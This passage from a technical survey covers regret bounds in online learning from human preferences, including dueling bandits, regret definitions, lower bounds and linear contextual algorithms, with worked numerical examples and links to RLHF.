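# Regret bounds for online learning from human preferences, and how they depend on the complexity of the model class

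## The learning problem and how regret is measured

In online learning from human preferences, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm called the learner improves its choices by asking people to compare options. In each round it shows a person two options, such as two search rankings or two answers to a question, and records which one the person prefers, but it never receives a score for either. The person gets only what the learner shows, so the harm adds up if the learner experiments too long or settles too early on a mediocre option. Regret measures this harm as the sum, over T rounds, of the gap between the best achievable value and the value of what the learner chose. A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee that this sum stays below some limit. Most known limits grow with the complexity of the class of models that the learner searches, and much of the theory concerns which measure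 of complexity has to appear in them.

*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) uses search engines as its motivating example. A company installs a search engine with K built-in ranking functions and wants the one that best suits its documents. The engine mixes the results of two rankings on one page, and the user's clicks show which ranking served better. The name comes from gambling. A slot machine is a "one-armed bandit", so a learner choosing among options with unknown payoffs faces a "multi-armed bandit", and "dueling" means that the options are compared in pairs.

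The same problem now arises in the fine-tuning of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model using people's comparisons of its answers. The usual reason for using comparisons, given by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, is that annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. Developers often collect the comparisons during training. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the early Claude and LLaMA 2 projects, which typically gave crowdworkers new models each week. The model's answers this week therefore determine what it can learn from next week's data. If the model gives the best answer only a tiny probability, sampling may never produce that answer for annotators to compare. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic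 Exploration in RLHF* (2025) identifies this weakness in the standard procedure.

Choosing comparisons well may greatly reduce the amount of labelling needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the results of conventional offline training with 200,000. In the offline training, every answer came from the starting model. Their method changed several things at once, including updating the model continuously and favouring comparisons with uncertain outcomes, so exploration accounts for only part of the reduction. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula given below exactly, though those of real raters may not.

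### The protocol, with a small example

Each round begins with a context x, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In fine-tuning, the context is a prompt. The learner picks two options, a¹ and a², usually by sampling them from policies. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each option in each context, so a language model is a policy over responses. The person returns one bit, y, which is 1 if they prefer a¹ and 0 if they prefer a². The learner then updates its estimates before the next round.

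Regret accrues in every round according to the quality of the options presented, but the learner never observes it. In the setting of *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014), the system earns the average utility of the two options it presents but observes only which one the user chooses. The learner therefore has to infer payoffs from choices, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it observes the payoff directly.

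In a simple example, one prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with hidden rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the hidden reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Probability that the better answer wins |
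|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| B against C | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| A against C | 1.0 | 0.731 |

The worst answer still beats the best one 27% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which is better. Yue and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed to settle a pair, which grows as one over the square of the distance between the winning probability and one half. By this bound, A against B takes about five and a half times as many comparisons as A against C. The learner can therefore rule out terrible options with few comparisons and uses most of its comparisons on the good ones.

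Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 5 to all three rewards leaves every probability in the table unchanged, so no amount of data could reveal the shift. This doesn't matter for regret, which also depends only on reward differences.

Once the learner has identified A as the best option, it can show A twice and incur no regret, but the answer is then a fair coin toss and carries no information. Ailon and colleagues call this pure exploitation. To learn anything, the learner has to show two different options, and unless they tie for best, at least one of them is worse than the best.

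### Preferences that no reward can produce

The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive in two ways. First, it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose three raters see the answers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; the third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but if the learner sends each comparison to a rater chosen at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. A hidden reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

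Majority preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows, under an assumption on the preference probabilities, that a reward function can represent which option in each pair wins more often if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter because it also constrains how often each option wins. Under this model, the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, both odds are 1.5, so the odds of A beating C must be 2.25, or about 69% of the time. A population in which A beats C only 55% of the time has no cycle but still violates the model.

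The general preference model drops the hidden reward. It allows any function P(x, a, b) for the probability that a beats b in context x, subject only to the reciprocity condition P(x, a, b) + P(x, b, a) = 1. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which a reward generates P. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) argues for the wider model, citing evidence that human judgments can be intransitive. Under the wider model, a best option may not exist. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the many assumptions that researchers add so that the learner has a target. A common one is that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time.

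### Three ways to charge the learner

When there is a hidden reward, the gap Δ(a) is the best option's reward minus the reward of a. In the example, Δ(A) = 0, Δ(B) = 0.4 and Δ(C) = 1. Researchers use these gaps in three ways.

Two-option regret counts both options shown, usually by adding (Δ(a¹) + Δ(a²))/2 in each round. Weak regret counts only the better option, so it adds the smaller of Δ(a¹) and Δ(a²). First-policy regret counts only the policy being learned, not the policy that supplies the other option, so it adds Δ(a¹) when the learned policy supplies a¹. Strictly, first-policy regret is calculated from the learned policy's expected reward, but both calculations give the same result when the policy puts all its probability on one option, as in the following run of six rounds.

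| Round | First option | Second option | Two-option regret | Weak regret | First-policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B | C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | A | C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | B | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The totals differ by almost a factor of three for the same behaviour, and on longer runs one total can grow linearly while the others stay constant. If the learner repeats round 4 for another 10,000 rounds, always comparing A with C, its two-option regret rises by 5,000 and the other two totals do not change.

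The smaller of the two gaps is at most Δ(a¹), which is at most the sum of both gaps. So weak regret never exceeds first-policy regret, and first-policy regret never exceeds twice the two-option regret. A bound on two-option regret therefore implies bounds on the other two measures that are at most twice as large, but a bound on either of those measures does not imply one on two-option regret.

The appropriate measure depends on whether showing a worse option alongside the best one harms the user. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) give the example of a food-delivery app, where a customer whose favourite restaurant is among the suggestions is not harmed by seeing another. With interleaved search results, by contrast, every result from the inferior ranking takes the place of a better one, so two-option regret is appropriate.

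First-policy regret comes from the theory of fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues split the learner into a "main agent", whose quality matters, and an "enhancer", which supplies informative comparisons. The enhancer's poor answers do not count toward regret, so it can be chosen only for the information it provides. Wu and colleagues draw the second answer in every round from the reference policy, the fixed model from which training started. Their algorithm can have a very small first-policy regret while half the answers people see never improve. First-policy regret is therefore a reasonable measure if the people are paid annotators and only the final model matters, but it would be a poor one for a service that learns from its customers.

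Bounds from different papers are hard to compare because names and conventions vary. Yue and colleagues call the sum over both options "strong regret", and *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) notes that later papers use the mean, which is half as large. Busa-Fekete and colleagues reserve "strong" for the larger of the two gaps. Chen and Frazier assign a regret of 1 whenever the learner fails to show the best option or, under a stricter definition, fails to show it twice. Yue and colleagues also measure each gap as the probability that the best option would beat the chosen one, minus one half. In the example these gaps are 0.099 for B and 0.231 for C, close to a quarter of the reward gaps, so the choice of scale hardly matters. It matters when reward gaps are large, since a gap of 10 counts as 10 on the reward scale but just under 0.5 on the probability scale.

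Cyclic preferences need a different definition of regret because no option is best. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, treat the comparison as a game and judge a learned policy by its result against its strongest opponent. In the cycle above, a policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three. Its probability of winning is 1/3, but 1/2 is achievable, so its regret is 1/6 per round. A policy that picks A, B and C with equal probability wins half the time against any opponent, so its regret is zero. This definition also measures the regret of only one policy, so it counts as first-policy regret. As in most theory of fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues also include in a policy's value a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which the example leaves out.

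### What the growth rates mean

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. A useful bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Three common rates are shown here without constant factors and with natural logarithms.

| Growth of regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| √T | 100 | 1,000 |
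| log T | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 |

If total regret equals √T after T rounds, extending a run from 10,000 to 1,000,000 rounds multiplies total regret by ten and lowers the average per round from 0.01 to 0.001. With logarithmic regret, the same extension increases the total by 50%. Constant regret means that the expected total stays below a fixed number however long the run lasts.

Whether constant regret is possible depends on how regret is measured. Chen and Frazier prove a constant bound for weak regret when there is a Condorcet winner. Their bound for two-option regret grows as log T, and an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The bounds differ because, under weak regret, the learner can keep comparing the best option with a challenger and gather evidence without adding regret. Under two-option regret, every informative comparison adds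 regret, and the learner has to keep making a few of them in case its early results were misleading by chance.

The constants in a regret bound can matter more than the rate. A regret of 100 · log T is 921 after 10,000 rounds, about nine times √T, and after a million rounds it is still larger, at 1,382 against 1,000. It falls below √T only later. These constants include complexity measures and some factors that grow exponentially.

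A developer who stops after T rounds can choose the final policy at random from the T learned policies. Its expected shortfall is then the first-policy regret divided by T. If regret is bounded by √T, the expected shortfall is at most 0.01 after 10,000 comparisons, and halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons. With a logarithmic bound, halving it takes only a little more than twice as many.

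Some bounds limit expected regret, and others limit regret with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user chooses. Setting δ = 1/T converts the second kind into the first. The bound then fails with probability at most 1/T, and regret in a failed run is at most proportional to T, so failures add at most a constant to expected regret.

### Estimation, exploration and realizability

With three answers, the learner can estimate every pair separately, but with millions of prompts and an astronomical number of possible responses, it has to generalise. It does so by searching a class of candidate functions, either rewards or preference probabilities, for those that fit the data. This creates two different difficulties.

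Estimation is the difficulty of telling the right candidate from candidates that fit by luck. In the running example the learner might know that the rewards are 1.0, 0.6 and 0 without knowing which answer has which. The class then has N = 6 members, one for each ordering. For a general finite class, suppose that every candidate receives a score for its predictions, an average over n independent comparisons with each term between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that one given candidate looks better than it should by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that any of the N candidates does so is at most N · e^(−2nε²). To push this below δ the learner needs

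n ≥ log(N/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, N. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a thousand candidates require about 576 comparisons and a million require about 921. This is why log N appears in nearly every bound for general classes. Online data are not independent, because earlier answers influence later questions, but refined inequalities still give a logarithmic dependence on N.

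For an infinite class, the logarithm of the covering number replaces log N. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a small distance of one of them. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses it to set the width of a confidence set, the collection of candidates that the data have not yet ruled out. For fine-tuning, the relevant class may be smaller than it looks, because the guarantee of Xiong and colleagues depends on the complexity of the reward and not on that of the language model. For example, a reward that judges politeness can be simple even when the text it judges is complex.

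The difficulty of exploration is obtaining data relevant to the choice at hand. A small log N guarantees accurate predictions for comparisons like those already made, but not for a pair the learner has never shown. Suppose one of 1,000 answers has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and the class has one candidate for each possible position of the good answer. Then log N is only 6.9. But when the learner compares two ordinary answers, every candidate that places the good answer elsewhere predicts that either is equally likely to win. Hundreds of candidates can therefore agree on all past data and still disagree about the next pair. The learner needs 500 rounds to show each answer once, and must repeat many of them because of noise. If the rewards depended on two or three known features of an answer, a few comparisons would give the learner information about all the others. The eluder dimension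 is the standard measure of how long a learner can keep meeting new comparisons on which candidates that fit the past data disagree. Ben Yahmed and colleagues credit Russo and Van Roy, who introduced it in 2013, with showing that covering numbers alone do not suffice for bandit problems.

Both measures rely on realizability, the assumption that the true reward or preference function is one of the candidates in the class. Without it, the learner can become confident in a wrong answer. If every candidate in the running example ranks B first, the learner ends up showing B twice in every round whatever people answer, and it incurs regret of 0.4 each time, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. A Bradley–Terry class also fails on cyclic preferences, but less obviously. Given equally many comparisons of each pair in the three-rater cycle, the best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the fitted model predicts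 a 50% chance for contests that one side wins two times in three. A larger class makes realizability more plausible, but it raises log N and may also raise the eluder dimension.

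## A finite set of options: regret that grows with their number

The K-armed dueling bandit has K options, no contexts, and an unknown winning probability for each pair. The learner has no features to generalise from, so K is the only measure of complexity. The options need not have hidden rewards, so the gap Δᵢ of option i is defined as the probability that the best option beats i, minus one half. Regret here means two-option regret unless stated otherwise.

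K options form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and a learner that tests each pair about log T times has regret of order K² log T. In the 2012 journal version of their paper, Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and Joachims reduced this to order (K/Δ) log T, where Δ is the smallest gap. They made three assumptions. The first is that the options have a total order, in which the higher of any two wins more than half the time. The second, strong stochastic transitivity, is that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k. The third, the stochastic triangle inequality, is that i's winning margin over k (its probability of winning, minus one half) is at most the sum of i's margin over j and j's margin over k.

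Every Bradley–Terry model with distinct rewards satisfies all of these assumptions. In the running example, A's margin over C is 0.231, which is larger than 0.099 and 0.146 but smaller than their sum. Real preferences may violate the assumptions. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) uses data on six ranking functions from the search engine of a scientific archive. Ranker 1 beats ranker 2 in 55% of comparisons and ranker 2 beats ranker 4 in 55%, but ranker 1 beats ranker 4 in only 54%. Strong transitivity requires at least 55%, and Bradley–Terry would require about 60%. The paper also uses the preferences of 5,000 Japanese people among 16 popular kinds of sushi, which have no total order, although mildly fatty tuna beats every other kind.

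### Four meanings of "best"

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, list four notions of the winner that researchers have studied.

| Winner | Definition | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option more than half the time | No |
| Copeland | Beats the largest number of other options | Yes, possibly with ties |
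| Borda | Has the highest average probability of beating another option picked at random | Yes, possibly with ties |
| Von Neumann | A random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against every option | Yes |

A Condorcet winner is also the Copeland winner and the von Neumann winner, but it may not be the Borda winner. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, with a Borda score of 0.55, but B's score is (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70. Without C, A would be the Borda winner, so the Borda ranking of two options depends on the other options in the set.

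If there is no Condorcet winner, the other three notions can disagree. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Each option beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners. A has the highest Borda score, 0.65. The von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over the options, with probability two-thirds on C and one-sixth on each of A and B.

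It is unclear how often a Condorcet winner exists in practice. Komiyama and colleagues put the probability above 90% for random subsets of rankers built from Microsoft's public search data. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) reports that a Microsoft dataset from the same family has no Condorcet winner.

The achievable regret rate depends on how the winner is defined. Against a Condorcet winner, regret can grow as slowly as log T when the gaps are fixed. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) measures regret by how many more opponents beat the options shown than beat the Copeland winner, and proves that this regret must also grow at least as fast as log T. But a near-tie between two options can leave the count of wins unsettled for a very long time, and *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) notes that learning the Copeland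 winner requires assuming some minimum gap. Borda regret can grow much faster, like T^(2/3).

### Why every inferior option has to lose many times

Number the options so that option 1 is the Condorcet winner. Komiyama and colleagues consider any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every problem with a Condorcet winner. They prove that, as T grows, its expected regret is at least

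log T · Σ_{i≠1} min_j (Δᵢ + Δⱼ) / (2 d(pᵢⱼ, 1/2)),

apart from terms that grow more slowly than log T. Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that i beats j, and the minimum runs over the options j that beat i. The function d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how quickly the tosses of a coin with heads probability p reveal that the probability is not q. For p close to one half, d(p, 1/2) is about 2(p − 1/2)².

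For any inferior option i, the proof compares the real problem with an altered one in which i narrowly beats every option that beats it or ties with it in the real problem. All other comparisons stay the same, so i is the Condorcet winner of the altered problem. The learner can tell the two problems apart only by comparing i with those options.

After n comparisons of i with some j, the record is typically about e^(n·d) times as likely under the real problem as under the altered one, where d stands for d(pᵢⱼ, 1/2). Suppose the learner stops when n·d = 0.9 log T. Such records then occur under the altered problem with probability about T^(−0.9). In those runs the learner dismisses i, which is the best option in the altered problem, and its regret is proportional to T. This adds regret of order T^(0.1) on average, which violates the condition that regret must grow more slowly than every power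 of T. So n has to reach about (log T)/d. The argument applies separately to each of the K − 1 inferior options, so the bound is a sum over them.

In the running example with T = 10,000, ruling out B takes about 470 comparisons with A, and ruling out C takes about 83. Each comparison adds half the gap to regret, so B, which is nearly as good as A, contributes about 23, while C, which is much worse, contributes less than 10. In general, ruling out option i takes on the order of log T/Δᵢ² comparisons. Each adds regret of order Δᵢ, so the option contributes regret of order log T/Δᵢ.

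Comparing a losing option with another loser can rule it out with less regret than comparing it with the best option. In an example from Komiyama and colleagues, option 1 beats each of three others 60% of the time, and those three beat one another in a cycle, 90% of the time. Comparing one of the three with the option that beats it 90% of the time rules it out with about one-ninth of the regret of comparing it with option 1. In their 16-ranker data from Microsoft, however, the difference averaged under 1.2%.

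The lower bound is the same for algorithms that only have to work when the options have a total order, so knowing that such an order exists cannot improve the leading term.

### One algorithm, step by step

Relative minimum empirical divergence (RMED), by Komiyama and colleagues, uses the quantity from the lower bound as a stopping rule.

1. Compare every pair once.
2. For each option i, add up the evidence against it, Iᵢ = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ · d(p̂ᵢⱼ, 1/2). Nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, and p̂ᵢⱼ is i's share of the wins. The sum covers only the options against which i has won at most half the time.
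3. Make the option with the least evidence against it the provisional best.
4. Keep as candidates all options whose evidence exceeds that of the provisional best by at most log t + f(K), where t is the current round and f(K) is a safety allowance.
5. Take the candidates in turn. Compare each with the provisional best if it has won at most half of their comparisons, or if no option has a record of at least half against it. Otherwise, compare it with the option that has beaten it most often.
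6. Update the evidence and the candidates, and continue from step 3.

When the provisional best comes up as a candidate and has a winning record against every other option, the algorithm pairs it with itself and incurs no regret if it is the best. e^(−Iᵢ) acts as the likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner, so an option drops out once this likelihood falls below roughly 1/t. Because log t keeps growing, the algorithm occasionally brings a rejected option back, which protects it against misleading early results. If B's results match its true probabilities and f(K) is zero, B drops out at round 10,000 after about 470 comparisons with A, the same number as in the lower bound.

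The leading term of RMED's regret matches the lower bound when option 1 is the most efficient opponent for every other option. A variant that searches for the most efficient opponent has a matching leading term in all cases. But the remaining terms can be large. In a simulation without the safety allowance, increasing the number of rankers from 16 to 128 multiplied regret by about 100. Even a small allowance reduced this effect considerably.

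### Regret when the gaps are tiny

A bound of order K log T/Δ grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks, but each mistake also adds less regret. If all gaps equal Δ, regret is at most ΔT. Ignoring logarithms, the worst case occurs when the two bounds, K/Δ and ΔT, are equal. This happens at Δ = √(K/T), where regret is about √(KT).

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) proves a bound of 4√(KT) + 1 on expected regret, even if the preferences change from round to round. The method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Each copy picks one of the two options and records a loss when its option loses. Each copy's losses depend on the other's choices, which change as it learns, so the algorithm must handle arbitrarily changing losses. The expected two-option regret is the average of the two copies' expected regrets. With fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner, the same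 method has regret of at most Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δᵢ plus smaller terms.

This improves on earlier guarantees at realistic values of T. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call RMED optimal because its constant matches the lower bound as T grows without limit. Saha and Gaillard object that RMED's bound also contains constants of order K² and 1/Δ². They make the same objection to the bound for relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), an earlier algorithm that judges each option by an optimistic estimate of its winning probabilities. Akash and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, of order √(KT) when preferences may change and Σ log T/Δᵢ when they are fixed. They also extend both guarantees to feedback on more than two options.

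Even without a Condorcet winner, the √(KT) bound holds against any fixed option, and therefore against any fixed mixture, including the von Neumann winner. If preferences are fixed, no single option beats the mixture of everything the learner showed by an expected margin of more than about 4√(K/T). This is weaker than a guarantee for each round. In the three-rater cycle, a learner that repeatedly shows A twice, then B twice, then C twice has no regret against any fixed option over a full rotation, but each of those rounds adds 1/6 to the regret as Wang, Hong and Wang measure it.

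### Borda regret and the T^(2/3) rate

Borda regret replaces the gap with the difference between the best Borda score and the average score of the two options shown. Saha and colleagues give an algorithm with expected regret of at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and prove that no algorithm can do better than order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) in the worst case. With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 21,500, while √(KT) is about 3,200.

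Their hard example shows why. Half the options are good and half are bad. Options in the same half tie, and good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one good option, the Borda winner, which beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. Because good options tie with each other, the learner can identify the winner only by comparing good options with bad ones. Each of these comparisons adds about 0.2 to regret, however small ε is.

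Finding the winner takes about K/ε² such comparisons. Settling for another good option instead adds regret of about εT. The two amounts are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), where both are K^(1/3) T^(2/3). Under Condorcet regret the learner avoids this problem because it can compare a near-best option with the best one, which adds little regret. The preferences in the hard example never change, so the slower rate comes from the Borda objective itself.

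With a fixed gap Δ between the best Borda score and all others, Saha and colleagues obtain regret of order (K/Δ²) log(KT), and they show that the K/Δ² factor is unavoidable. The 2026 algorithm of Akash and colleagues adapts to fixed or changing preferences without advance information about which applies, but when all gaps are equal, its bound for fixed preferences is about K times as large as that of Saha and colleagues.

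### What has changed since

The 2012 rate and the 2015 lower bound both still hold, though the rate no longer requires transitivity assumptions. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) builds on the lower bound for learners that can observe both rewards and comparisons.

*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) finds the Condorcet winner through knockout tournaments on groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more options. Only the winner's own matches have to be decided correctly, so the other options don't need to be ranked. With fixed gaps, this takes a number of comparisons proportional to K. The learner can then show the winner as both options, which gives two-option regret of order K log T, or keep testing it against challengers, which gives weak regret of order K that doesn't grow with T. Chen and Frazier's earlier bound on weak regret was of order K² when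 they assumed only that a Condorcet winner exists. A 2024 algorithm had already reached order K by a different method.

The tournament method can stall when two losing options are nearly tied. In Wang and Ding's simulations, the winner beat each other option 80% of the time, but once the smallest margin between any two options fell to 0.05, their algorithms failed to finish the identification stage within a million rounds. A learner given a lower bound on the winner's margin over the other options can end such matches early. It is an open question whether the learner can find such a bound during the process and keep the guarantees.

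*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies a related difficulty: the learner can rule out option i quickly by comparing it with an opponent that beats it decisively, but has to find that opponent first. The paper's bound therefore has separate terms for finding a strong opponent and for confirming the result. If s of the K options are strong opponents for i, the search term is proportional to K/s.

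### Ten options, a thousand, and all possible texts

Suppose the best option beats each of the others 60% of the time, the others all tie with one another, and T is 1,000,000. Every gap is then 0.1. The upper bounds in the table are from Saha and Gaillard.

| | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading term of the lower bound | 309 | 34,272 |
| Upper bound that uses the gaps | 6,132 | 672,068 |
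| Upper bound that ignores the gaps | 12,650 | 126,492 |
| Regret of never showing the best option | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With ten options, both upper bounds are well below the regret of a learner that never shows the best option, but with a thousand they are above it and so guarantee nothing after a million comparisons. The bound that uses the gaps becomes informative only after about 7.5 million comparisons. Better constants would not help much, because the leading term of the lower bound also grows about a hundredfold between ten and a thousand options.

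For a language model, the options are all the texts it could produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. A learner that treats these answers as unrelated could show only a negligible fraction of them. Ben Yahmed and colleagues note that when the set of options is this large or infinite, researchers usually assume a reward function with unknown parameters, often a linear one, which lets the learner generalise across options.

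## Linear and general reward classes: optimism and the eluder dimension

Suppose every answer has d known features, such as its length or politeness, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ(x, a) is the vector of feature values and θ* is the vector of unknown weights. Every comparison then gives information about the same d weights, so regret depends on d instead of the number of possible answers.

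Saha studied this problem in 2021 under the Bradley–Terry model. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, allowed other links between rewards and winning probabilities, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution in place of the logistic function. Both papers give algorithms with two-option regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Their proofs have four steps, which the theory of general reward classes also follows.

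### Estimating the weights and the error

Let z_t be the difference between the features of the two options shown in round t. The first option wins with probability σ(⟨θ*, z_t⟩). The learner estimates θ* by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. It minimises

Σ_s [log(1 + e^⟨θ, z_s⟩) − y_s ⟨θ, z_s⟩] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where y_s is 1 if the first option won round s and 0 otherwise. The last term is a penalty on large weights that guarantees a single solution, θ̂_t.

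How precisely θ̂_t estimates each feature's weight depends on which comparisons the learner has made. The matrix V_t = λI + Σ_{s<t} z_s z_sᵀ summarizes these comparisons, and the uncertainty of a pair with feature difference z is w_t(z) = √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z). For example, if the two features are accuracy and politeness and λ = 4, then after the learner compares 100 pairs that differ by 1 in accuracy alone and four that differ by 1 in politeness alone, V_t is diagonal with entries 104 and 8. A new pair that differs by 1 in accuracy alone has uncertainty 1/√104, or about 0.10, while one that differs by 1 in politeness alone has uncertainty 1/√8, or about 0.35.

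Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, state the error bound with explicit constants. Suppose that feature vectors have length at most 1, θ* has length at most B, and λ = 4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated reward gap of every pair in every round is then at most β · w_t(z), where

β = κ [½ √(d log(1 + T/d) + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2B].

The curvature constant κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over possible reward gaps, converts errors in probabilities into errors in rewards. The confidence set is the ellipsoid around θ̂_t containing the weight vectors that satisfy the error bound. Its radius β grows like √d because the learner estimates d weights.

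### Choosing the pair

Saha's algorithm, MaxInP (for "maximum informative pair"), first discards the options that are clearly not the best. It keeps option a only if, for every other option b, the estimated lead of b over a is at most β times the uncertainty of the pair. It then shows the two remaining options whose comparison is most uncertain.

This choice limits regret. When the error bound holds, the best option a* is never discarded. If another option a also remains, the estimated lead of a* over a is at most β times that pair's uncertainty, and the estimate is wrong by at most the same amount, so the true gap is at most 2β times the uncertainty. The displayed pair has the largest uncertainty of all remaining pairs, w_t, so both displayed options are within 2βw_t of the best, and the round's two-option regret is at most 2βw_t.

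CoLSTIM, the algorithm of Bengs and colleagues, first picks the option that maximises estimated reward plus random noise scaled to the option's uncertainty. The second option maximises the estimated lead over the first plus a multiple of the pair's uncertainty. The noise can be so small that the first choice is practically greedy, but Bengs and colleagues point out that the optimistic second choice still keeps the algorithm exploring. If the first option is exactly greedy and the multiple is β, a calculation like the one for MaxInP shows that the round's regret is at most 1.5βw_t.

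### Why uncertainty runs out

Total regret is now at most 2β Σ w_t. The remaining step is to show that the learner cannot keep finding uncertain pairs. The elliptical potential lemma shows this using the determinant of V_t, which grows as the ellipsoid shrinks.

Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + w_t². In the two-feature example, one more politeness comparison raises the second diagonal entry from 8 to 9 and the determinant from 832 to 936. The ratio is 1.125, which is 1 + 1/8. So an uncertain comparison makes the determinant jump, and the determinant can't grow very large. Each feature difference has length at most 2, so each round adds at most 4 to the sum of the diagonal entries. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when growth is spread evenly over all d directions. With λ = 4, it therefore grows over T rounds by a factor of at most (1 + T/d)^d. Taking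 logarithms gives

Σ log(1 + w_t²) ≤ d log(1 + T/d).

Because λ = 4, no w_t² exceeds 1, and for numbers between 0 and 1 we have w² ≤ 2 log(1 + w²). Hence

Σ w_t² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

With ten features and a million rounds, the right-hand side is only 230. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this bound on the sum of squares also bounds the sum, Σ w_t ≤ √(T Σ w_t²), which is at most about 15,200 in this example. Multiplying the bound on the sum by 2β gives regret of order κd√T, times a logarithm. One factor of √d comes from β and reflects the difficulty of estimating d weights, and the other comes from the lemma and reflects the d directions that the learner has to explore.

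The constants are large. For d = 10, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound after a million rounds is about 2.2 million, which is more than the 2 million regret of the worst possible learner. After a hundred million rounds, the bound is about 29 million and the worst possible regret is 200 million, so by then the bound guarantees learning.

### Is d√T the best possible rate?

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove that regret of order d√T is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In their hard case, the feature vectors of the available options fill the unit ball in every round. For any algorithm, there are then weights θ* for which expected regret is at least of order d√T when T exceeds both d and 72d²/B².

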